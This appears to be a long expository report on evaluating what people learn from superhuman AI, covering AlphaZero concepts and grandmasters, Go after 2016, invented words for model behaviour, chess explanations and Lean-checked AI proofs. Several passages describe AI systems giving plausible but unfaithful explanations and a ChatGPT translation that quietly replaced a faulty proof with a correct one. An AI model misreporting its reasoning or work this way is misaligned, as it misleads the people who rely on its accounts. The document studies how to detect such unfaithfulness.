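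The experiment with AI students did include a control, a student that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student that studied a concept also got better at random positions, so some of what it learned was general. Grandmasters could similarly spend the hour on AlphaZero's lines from random positions and then take the same test. Alternatively, each player could study three concepts and take a test on six. Priming should help with all six, while learning a concept should help mainly with the three they studied.

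Such an experiment would need many more players. Suppose that players solved 47% of the puzzles on concepts they had studied and 36% on the others, so that about half the gain came from priming. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take

n = 7.84 × (0.47 × 0.53 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 0.11² ≈ 311

puzzles of each kind. If each player solved 12 of each kind, that would be 26 players. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because learning something new to humanity may require people at the frontier of human knowledge. With weaker players it would be easier to reach the necessary numbers, but an idea that is new to them might be familiar to a champion.

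### A bishop move that provokes a weakness

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead, which gives Black a reason to drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

The pawn move that the detour provokes weakens the position of Black's king, so the detour only seems to waste time. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. White still has the better position because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess, but doing so to prepare a long-term queen sacrifice is unusual.

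A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and, in one continuation, later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, but afterwards called the queen move "useful" and the plan to advance the pawn "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept but, after studying the solutions, solved two of four new ones.

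The example shows what learning could look like, but it is weak evidence that it happened. Suppose a grandmaster has a 25% chance of solving any puzzle and learns nothing. The probability of solving none of the first four is 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, and the probability of solving at least two of the next four is about 0.26. Both would happen about 8% of the time, so we would expect about one of the 13 concepts to show this pattern or a stronger one by chance.

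It is also hard to say what the grandmaster would have learned. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They also compared its vector with those of human-labelled concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. But without an agreed description, an evaluator can only score players' moves, and can't ask them to state the concept and mark their answers.

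### AlphaZero's own move as the answer key

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is the right criterion for testing whether grandmasters understand AlphaZero, as in any test of simulatability. It is an imperfect measure of whether they learned better chess, because AlphaZero's move is only a very good guess at the best one. A grandmaster gets no credit for finding an equally strong alternative but gets a point for repeating an error by AlphaZero.

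The rise from 25% to 47% therefore shows that the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often. They probably also chose better moves, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but the study did not measure the quality of their moves separately.

An evaluator could have a different strong program estimate how much each chosen move lowers the player's chance of winning. Suppose the program gives a player a 62% chance of winning after AlphaZero's move, 61% after one alternative and 40% after another. All-or-nothing scoring marks both alternatives equally wrong, although one lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point and the other by 22. The second program could still share some of AlphaZero's errors. The only answer key in chess that doesn't depend on a program's judgement is an endgame tablebase, a database with the proven result of every position with only a few pieces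 left. Schut and colleagues excluded positions covered by tablebases, so their puzzles can't be checked against one.

Scoring only the final move also discards information. According to the preprint, the grandmasters' written thoughts sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move even though they chose a different one, perhaps because they were overthinking. Crediting them for mentioning the move would show whether the lesson brought new ideas to mind. But a grandmaster may mention several moves per puzzle, so an evaluator would have to apply the same rule before and after the lesson, and report this score separately from the score for final moves.

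Grandmasters also sometimes found the right move through wrong reasoning, and the researchers did not accept these answers. This makes lucky guesses less of a problem, but someone has to judge the reasoning. Judges who know which answers came after the lesson may read them more generously, so it would be better to hide this from them.

### Playing strength as an end-task measure

The researchers could ask AlphaZero for its move in any position. When nobody can query a concept in this way, Kim and colleagues' fallback is to see whether the player's results improve. Chess has a standard measure of results, the Elo rating, which predicts a player's average score against an opponent. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated D points above an opponent should average

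E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The advantage of this measure is that it doesn't depend on any machine's evaluation of moves. If a player learns a bad idea from AlphaZero, opponents will exploit it.

However, a few new concepts are unlikely to change a grandmaster's results very much. Suppose that they are worth 20 rating points. Against opponents who used to be equally strong, the player's average score would rise from 0.500 to 0.529. If half the games are draws, the score per game has a variance of 0.125, and detecting the change with 80% power would take

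n = 7.84 × 0.125 / 0.029² ≈ 1,165

games. Even at 100 games a year, that is more than a decade, during which the player would learn many other things. A group of players would produce the games sooner, and half of them could go without the lesson as a control. Researchers could also start games from positions where the concept applies, which would make its effect larger and easier to detect, though less representative of ordinary play.

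Another limitation of ratings is that they only compare players with one another. If everyone learns the same ideas from a machine, everyone plays better, but the ratings may not change. Researchers need to measure the quality of players' moves to find out whether the whole profession has improved.

### Professional Go players after 2016

Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, provides this kind of evidence. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and such programs have since become standard study tools. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had a rating above 3,900, while the later program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the formula above, the best human could expect to score less than one point in 1,000 games against it.

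Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another program that plays better than any person, to score each one:

decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning after its own move and 52% after the player's, the player's move scores 97. These scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose markedly after 2016.

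Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had only memorised the programs' moves. They excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the other 60% had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that no earlier game in the data had. Like the new puzzles in the chess study, these positions test whether people can apply what they have learned to unfamiliar positions.

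Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier, and their new moves improved more than their other moves. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, first new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

KataGo is itself a program, so some of the rise may mean that players have become more like the programs they study with. KataGo's estimated win rates may also be too optimistic for people, who might not find the precise moves needed to keep the advantage. But good alternative moves get nearly full credit, and the scores cover decades of real competition.

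These data can't establish the cause. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI made players try new moves and whether this in turn improved their decisions. Other changes in training or competition after 2016 could have contributed. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, cites a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes a general improvement over time a less likely explanation. But the players weren't assigned to the army at random, and military service might affect their play in other ways, for example by leaving less time for practice.

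The timing is also less clear than the date of AlphaGo's victory suggests. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) measured "strategic tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when many unsettled areas of the board depend on each other, so that a single move can affect several of them. It was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then remained above its earlier level.

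The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues point out that an earlier generation of Go programs, such as Crazy Stone, appeared around then. But those programs were much weaker than AlphaGo, so it is less clear what top professionals would have learned from them, and human play may have been changing for other reasons. The data are also coarse, with about 150 games per four-year period, so the start date is approximate.

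This doesn't contradict the flat trend that Shin and colleagues found before 2016, because tension describes the style of play, not its quality. Among human games, tension is highest in those of beginners, who get into many local fights, and it falls as players improve. Still, comparing only the average tension before and after 2016 would have made AlphaGo seem responsible for a change that was already under way.

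Professional Go players seem to have learned from programs by studying their moves and win rates, without anyone extracting concepts from a network. To show that extracting concepts is worthwhile, researchers would need a more demanding comparison in the chess study, between an hour of studying AlphaZero's concepts and an hour of ordinary analysis with a chess program.

### A controlled experiment with a simpler game

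*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with both a control group and a score that does not depend on the machine's judgement. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid such losses, but a program found the strategy after training on 1,000 networks.

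The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three players in the first generation were machines. From the second generation on, participants saw the scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. They watched that player's moves, copied them and then tried the same network themselves. Later, they solved new networks on their own.

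In nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, but the other six had lost it. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered it, and four others then learned it. In the last generation, populations that had started with machines scored on average 229 points more than the all-human ones (95% confidence interval 72 to 407).

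Brinkmann and colleagues measured points separately from agreement with the machines' moves, and both were higher in these populations. Measuring points separately avoids the main weakness of using AlphaZero's moves as the answer key, because people who had copied useless habits from the machine would have agreed with it more without earning more points.

But the task made learning much easier than chess does. The researchers had designed it so that people would rarely find the strategy themselves but could easily learn it and see that it worked. A chess player may have to wait many moves to find out whether AlphaZero's idea was good, and can still lose the game for other reasons. The task's strategy is also easy to put into words. In the populations that had started with machines, about 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation described it when asked how they had played, although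 they had only watched someone else's moves.

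## Testing a model's own words for what it knows

AlphaZero could only show the grandmasters moves. A language model can also explain how it judges an answer or why it prefers a move, but the explanation may be wrong, so an evaluator has to test both the explanation and what people learn from it.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and cites earlier convictions, when it actually relied on the defendant's postcode. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this possibly the worst case in a courtroom, because the judge may act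 on the explanation.

People can't recognise a faithful explanation by reading it, since they would already have to understand the model. Better decisions on a task don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to be somewhat unfaithful, because it simplifies, and recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks or inputs.

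### Working it out together

Kim and colleagues concede that "models do not know why they behave as they do", and compare them to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the grammar. For instance, a model that performs badly on long documents may not suggest using shorter ones.

They reply that the model and the user can work out the reasons together, which they call co-discovery. The user acts like a friend who asks clarifying questions and proposes hypothetical cases. For example, if a model claims to prefer short answers, the user can have it rate a long and a short version of the same answer. If the model rates the long one higher, they can look for a better account of its preferences.

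Testing a model's claims against its behaviour makes the explanation less dependent on the model's self-knowledge, because the behaviour can contradict the claims. But Kim and colleagues support the idea with an analogy rather than an experiment, and the test works only if someone thinks of the right cases to try. A user could also run the same comparisons without asking the model to explain anything, so an evaluator would need to include that condition as a control.

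### Inventing a word for a machine concept

If people call the answers a model rates highly "good", they may assume the model's standard is the same as theirs. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) therefore proposes neologisms, new words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share.

The researchers trained a new word to stand for the language model Gemma's own standard for a good response. Gemma wrote several responses to each question and scored them, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as training examples. When they then used the new word to ask for "extremely good" responses, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores,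 so the word had captured part of its standard.

The position paper acknowledges that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. It suggests judging a word by whether people can do something useful with it, such as asking for responses that are short but still good by the model's standard.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) developed the method further and tested whether a model can define such words. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new token and copy its starting embedding from an ordinary word such as "accurate" or "single". They add "Give me a … answer" to a question, with the new word in the gap, and pair the prompt with two responses, one that has the desired property and one that is typical of the model. Training adjusts only the new word's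 embedding, making the desired response more likely. Without the new word in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as before.

They trained seven words on a small version of Gemma, with 2,100 examples each. The words stood for long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers. Gemma never saw a description of these properties, but the researchers knew what each word should mean because they had chosen the examples. They therefore had known answers to check against, as they would with a planted fault.

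### Putting the definition in the word's place

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to define the new words by requesting synonyms and by giving it 12 prompts, such as a request to describe what kind of responses the word refers to. They wrote the opening words of each reply so that Gemma would continue with a description. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into one instruction.

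They then replaced the new word with the definition and checked whether the behaviour returned. This substitution test, which they call plug-in evaluation, gives the score

gap closed = (result with the definition − usual result) / (training examples − usual result)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. When the researchers used the synonym "statement" and asked for a "statement" answer, the average was 7.0 sentences, which closed (7.0 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 86% of the gap.

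| Property | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions worked nearly as well as the words themselves for five of the seven properties. They failed most clearly for frequent use of "like", whose definition mentioned the word only as one detail of a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone".

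Many of the synonyms seem to reflect the embedding's starting point rather than what it learned. The researchers started the new word for frequent use of "like" from the embedding of "single", and Gemma suggested the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. An evaluator could retrain each word from a different starting point and keep only the synonyms that appear both times.

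A high score does not guarantee an accurate definition either. The definition of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself. It called for random words, strings of characters and misspellings. The researchers, however, had generated the training examples by asking for factually wrong or otherwise incorrect answers. Gibberish scores well because it is wrong, but someone who read this definition would expect gibberish instead of fluent falsehoods. Comparing the answers on other properties too, such as length and coherence, would reveal the difference.

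It is also unclear how much of a long definition comes from Gemma's knowledge of itself. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini included "like" in the definition because the word appeared often in Gemma's replies. An evaluator could check this by giving Gemini ordinary answers produced with the new word, without any self-descriptions, and seeing whether it writes an equally good definition.

### A synonym that works only for machines

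In an informal experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word for single-sentence answers. Its reply began by falsely claiming that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Yet when the researchers asked Gemma for a "lack" answer, the average length fell from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences, which closes 65% of the gap to a single sentence. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu, for example, listed three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not involved in the training, and reduced its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

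Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" does well on the substitution test, but few people would guess that it means a short answer. The test shows that a definition affects the model in the right way, but an evaluator still has to check whether people can understand it.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the training with another model, Mistral 7B. The new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for plain instructions. The new word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for plain instructions. The new words were therefore not clearly better for controlling the model.

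When asked for synonyms of the child-friendly word, Mistral gave sensible ones, including "childlike" and "simple". When asked to describe such answers, it sometimes invented words, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It still gave a reasonable definition of "Poornessily", as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that the model was trying to write the new word itself, which Hewitt and colleagues had prevented in their experiments. Park and colleagues did not put any of these definitions through the substitution test.

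### Recovering a hidden chess move

Chess is also useful for testing explanations because an evaluator can list every legal move and check each one with a strong program. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tested whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move it is supposed to justify. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Parfenova removed explicit mentions of the move from each explanation, then gave a language model the position and the remaining text and asked it to name the move.

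She used two answer keys, GPT-4.1-mini's own move and the puzzle's solution. When GPT-4.1-mini also read the explanations, it recovered its own move 38% to 40% of the time and the solution only 6% to 9% of the time. The explanations therefore pointed to the model's choice much more than to the right answer. (Over 40% of its choices were not even usable legal moves.)

But GPT-4.1-mini might have picked the same move again from the position alone. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, recovered its move only 6% to 10% of the time. Parfenova ran controls with these two readers on 50 of the puzzles:

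| What the reader received | Llama named GPT's move | Qwen named GPT's move |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanations helped so little that the difference could be due to chance. These controls did not include GPT-4.1-mini as a reader, so it is hard to tell how much of its 38% to 40% came from the explanations.

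In an audit of 60 explanations, 57% still contained clues after the standard masking, mostly words about promoting a pawn. Stricter masking removed all the clues covered by the audit, but "this pawn will promote" may be the actual reason for a move, so removing it can make a good explanation seem uninformative.

Fluent chess language was a poor guide to whether a move was correct. In rook endings, when the explanation mentioned a typical idea for such endings, readers recovered the model's move 52% of the time, and the move was correct 9% of the time. When the explanation didn't mention one, the figures were 40% and 14%. Parfenova describes recoverability as a behavioural proxy for faithfulness, because a model could choose a move for one reason and then write a different, equally specific justification for it.

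### A chess model that explains its moves

GPT-4.1-mini is a weak chess player, so its explanations often defend bad moves. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) describes a much stronger player called QUEEN, which connects a small language model to Leela, a chess network that plays extremely well but cannot explain its moves. The researchers first trained the connection with questions about positions, such as which pieces can give check. They then trained QUEEN over seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, another language model merged these analyses into one explanation, and the researchers trained QUEEN on the result.

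They assessed three aspects of the explanations, each with a different judge:

- **Accuracy** measures whether QUEEN recommends good moves. In 32 games against chess programs, it achieved an estimated rating of 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on Lichess. With so few games, the margin of error is probably about 100 points or more.
- **Substantiation** measures whether the continuation that QUEEN predicts holds up. The judge was Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, which counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10%. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, 68.8% of QUEEN's lines contained no mistakes, compared with 65.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
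- **Coherence** concerns the prose, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 3.51 for its choice of variations to discuss, 4.45 for fluency and only 2.76 for its use of chess concepts.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own explanations 3.61 on chess concepts. It may favour its own style, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored higher than QUEEN, with 3.30. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute QUEEN's low score to invented or misapplied chess ideas that can persist from one round of training to the next. A model can therefore play at about grandmaster level and still describe its ideas badly. There is no equivalent of Stockfish's evaluations for checking the explanations, and a language model's ratings can't show whether a chess player would learn anything from them.

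The researchers were also concerned that QUEEN might copy Leela's move and then add a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's 53.8% of the time. This makes copying unlikely, but QUEEN's explanation could still differ from the actual reason for its move.

### Motifs judged by a program and by chess masters

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, October 2026) tests whether the ideas in an explanation apply beyond one position. Each idea, or motif, is a short program that returns true or false for a given position. One example is "the player to move is ahead in material".

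For each of 100 positions from master-level games, they compare Stockfish's best move with a weaker one. A language model sees eight positions that can arise from these moves, four from each, and proposes motifs that should hold after the best move but not after the weaker one. A program then tests each motif on 24 new positions that Stockfish has evaluated. Eight keep the advantage, eight follow the weaker move, and eight are near misses, in which the player starts with the best move but later throws the advantage away. The motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies:

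score = min(accuracy after the best move, accuracy after the weaker move, accuracy on near misses)

The near misses show which motifs are superficial. "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly, but if the pawn is also in every near miss, the motif scores 0. When asked directly, language models mostly proposed motifs of this kind. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% on average.

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, first has the model collect more general motifs. In 100 attempts, it proposes motifs and keeps those that are more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, unless they largely duplicate an existing motif. Being ahead in material, for example, occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp then selects the motifs that best fit the move it has to explain. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%.

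Fifteen titled chess masters also compared explanations from BinProp and direct prompting, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better explained why a position favoured one side. They preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%). On questions where the masters were unanimous, they preferred it 74.6% of the time (48.4% to 94.7%). Both intervals include 50%, so the preference could be due to chance.

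The masters often disagreed, which limits how high the result could have been. Two masters who judged the same question made the same choice 63% of the time. If each master has the same probability p of choosing the more popular explanation on every question, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63, so p ≈ 0.75

Even a method that always produced the more popular explanation would then win only about 75% of the choices, so BinProp's 59.9% is better than it looks, though still uncertain.

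The masters judged whether the motifs were plausible, and the program tested whether they applied to new positions. Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether the motifs reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. A high-scoring motif may also be hard for people to use, because it may predict Stockfish's evaluations without giving a player a clear idea to remember. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combined several ideas. One of these could hold because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king.

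### What each test would miss

| Test | Judge | Answer key | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a new word with its definition | A counting program or a language model | The behaviour in the training examples | A definition that works on the model but means nothing to people |
| Recover a hidden move | Language models | The model's own move, or the puzzle's solution | A specific justification that the model made up afterwards |
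| Check the predicted line of play | Stockfish | Stockfish's evaluations | Good chess analysis that had no influence on the model's choice |
| Rate the prose | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Errors that the judge shares or overlooks |
| Test motifs on new positions | A program | Stockfish's evaluations | A rule too complicated for a person to use |
| Choose the better explanation | Chess masters | None | A convincing but unfaithful explanation |

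None of these tests measures whether a reader learned anything. For the invented words, an evaluator could add a simulatability test. People would read a definition, see two answers to the same question, and choose the one that Gemma wrote when the prompt contained the new word. With "lack" as the definition, people might do little better than the 50% expected from guessing, while "answer in one sentence" should bring them close to 100%. A definition that does well on both this test and the substitution test is useful to the person and has the right effect on the model.

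A test of faithfulness would have to change the fact that the model's explanation cites. If a chess model's stated reason for a move is that an enemy pawn is undefended, the evaluator could add a defender and see whether the model still chooses the move. As a control, the evaluator would make an equally small change that leaves the pawn undefended. If adding the defender alters the choice much more often than the control does, the stated reason probably mattered.

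This works only if the model's choices are fairly stable. Parfenova moved a king or a pawn in 25 chess puzzles, without choosing the changes to affect the stated reasons, and the language model Mistral-7B changed its move in 96% of the altered positions. If a model reacts to almost any change, the comparison would reveal very little about its reasons.

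## Checking results that no one person can judge alone

In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted an AI system's proof of a conjecture he had helped to pose, although he did not yet understand the proof. Whether a claim is true and whether anyone understands it are separate questions that may need different evaluation methods. Both questions apply to conversational explainers because, as Kim and colleagues point out, much of what a model could teach may be beyond what the person talking to it can understand.

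In mathematics, a computer can often settle whether a claim is true. Most other claims have no such checker, so researchers rely on experts' answers, on debates between AI systems, or on several people who each check a part.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. They measured speed by how many times a computer has to read from a long string of zeros and ones to answer a yes-or-no question about it. An ordinary computer reads one bit at a time, while a quantum computer can spread each read over many positions. If the string has a hidden pattern, such as a repeating sequence, the quantum computer may need exponentially fewer reads. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no exponential advantage on most random strings.

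The conjecture itself is about polynomials. Let p be a polynomial of degree d in n bits, with values that always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of bit i is the average squared change in p when that bit flips:

influence of bit i = average of (p(x) − p(x with bit i flipped))²

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes p by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The other three bits have influences of only 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. According to the conjecture, every such polynomial has a bit with an influence of at least

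c × (v/d)ᵏ

where v is the variance of p, and c and k are positive constants that are the same for every polynomial, however many bits it has.

After T reads, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by repeatedly reading the most influential unread bit until the remaining bits hardly matter. In the example, reading x₄ alone narrows p to either between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9.

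The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run and later improved the result twice.

### What Lean certified and what people had to check

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the proof: Lean had certified it, and human experts had read and understood it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. A component called the kernel then checks that every step follows. Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the kernel accepted both the main theorem and the paper's version of the original conjecture.

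Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret Lean certificates, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement.

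A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalised the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture but accidentally allowed the constant c to depend on n, the number of bits. The statement would then follow from the elementary fact that some bit always has an influence of at least 4v/n. Lean would accept the proof, but with a million bits the guarantee would be almost useless, and the conjecture would still be open. Only a person who knows why the conjecture matters would notice the mistake.

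The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture needs only basic notions such as polynomials and averages, so an expert can read its formal statement fairly easily. Other formal statements are much longer. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that they are right.

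Some certificates cover less than a reader might assume. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. In about 38 of 290 cases, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary.

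An evaluator also has to rule out shortcuts, such as an extra axiom or the placeholder "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Lean's package index describes a tool called Comparator for this purpose. The evaluator writes the statement in one file and lists the permitted axioms, and Comparator checks whether another file proves that statement using only those axioms. It can also repeat the check with a second kernel, in case the first has a bug.

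Even running the check can be difficult. Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

A certificate for a theorem doesn't guarantee that the proof people read is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its translation, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the certificate might have believed that the original proof was sound.

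Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. One estimate in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean version uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker estimate by a slightly different route. They accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they recommend that mathematicians review the written proof as they would any other.

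Similarly, checking only a model's answer would not reveal that its explanation was unfaithful.

### How experts came to understand the proof

Four researchers who had proved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in August 2026 studied PSI's proof and wrote a guide for other experts, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). The guide organises the argument around four main steps and relates each to earlier mathematics. It uses weaker constants than PSI's to make the ideas clearer. The researchers used Anthropic's public models to help them understand the proof, which AI had found.

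Other mathematicians can learn from the guide, but not from the Lean certificate, which ideas made the proof work, and they might use those ideas elsewhere. Expert reading also provides some evidence that the proof is correct, but it is fallible. In 2019, Aaronson wrote about an earlier attempt to prove the conjecture, and that attempt turned out to be fallacious.

People can also misunderstand a theorem that they rightly believe. Aaronson complains that a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on social media that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. The theorem rules out only one kind of advantage, which Aaronson and Ambainis had never expected to exist. It does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern.

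To test whether readers understand the proof, an evaluator could change one of the theorem's conditions and ask what goes wrong. For example, the conjecture requires p to stay between 0 and 1. Without this condition, we could add up n bits and divide by √n. The variance would be 1/4 for every n, but each bit would have an influence of only 1/n, so no bit would matter much. A reader who understands the proof should be able to find the step that uses the condition, but one who has only memorised the four steps may not.

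### A counterexample that anyone can check

Checking the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by hand takes an expert. In July 2026, an AI system helped find a result that anyone who knows school algebra can largely check, but that was hard to understand.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map never sends two points that are very close together to the same place. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends any two points to the same place, and another polynomial map can reverse it.

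The counterexample, which mathematicians found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable, turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second of these, the third coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the rest of the calculation is just as simple.

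In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, a different proof assistant from Lean. Their entry is dated July 20, the same date as the announcement.

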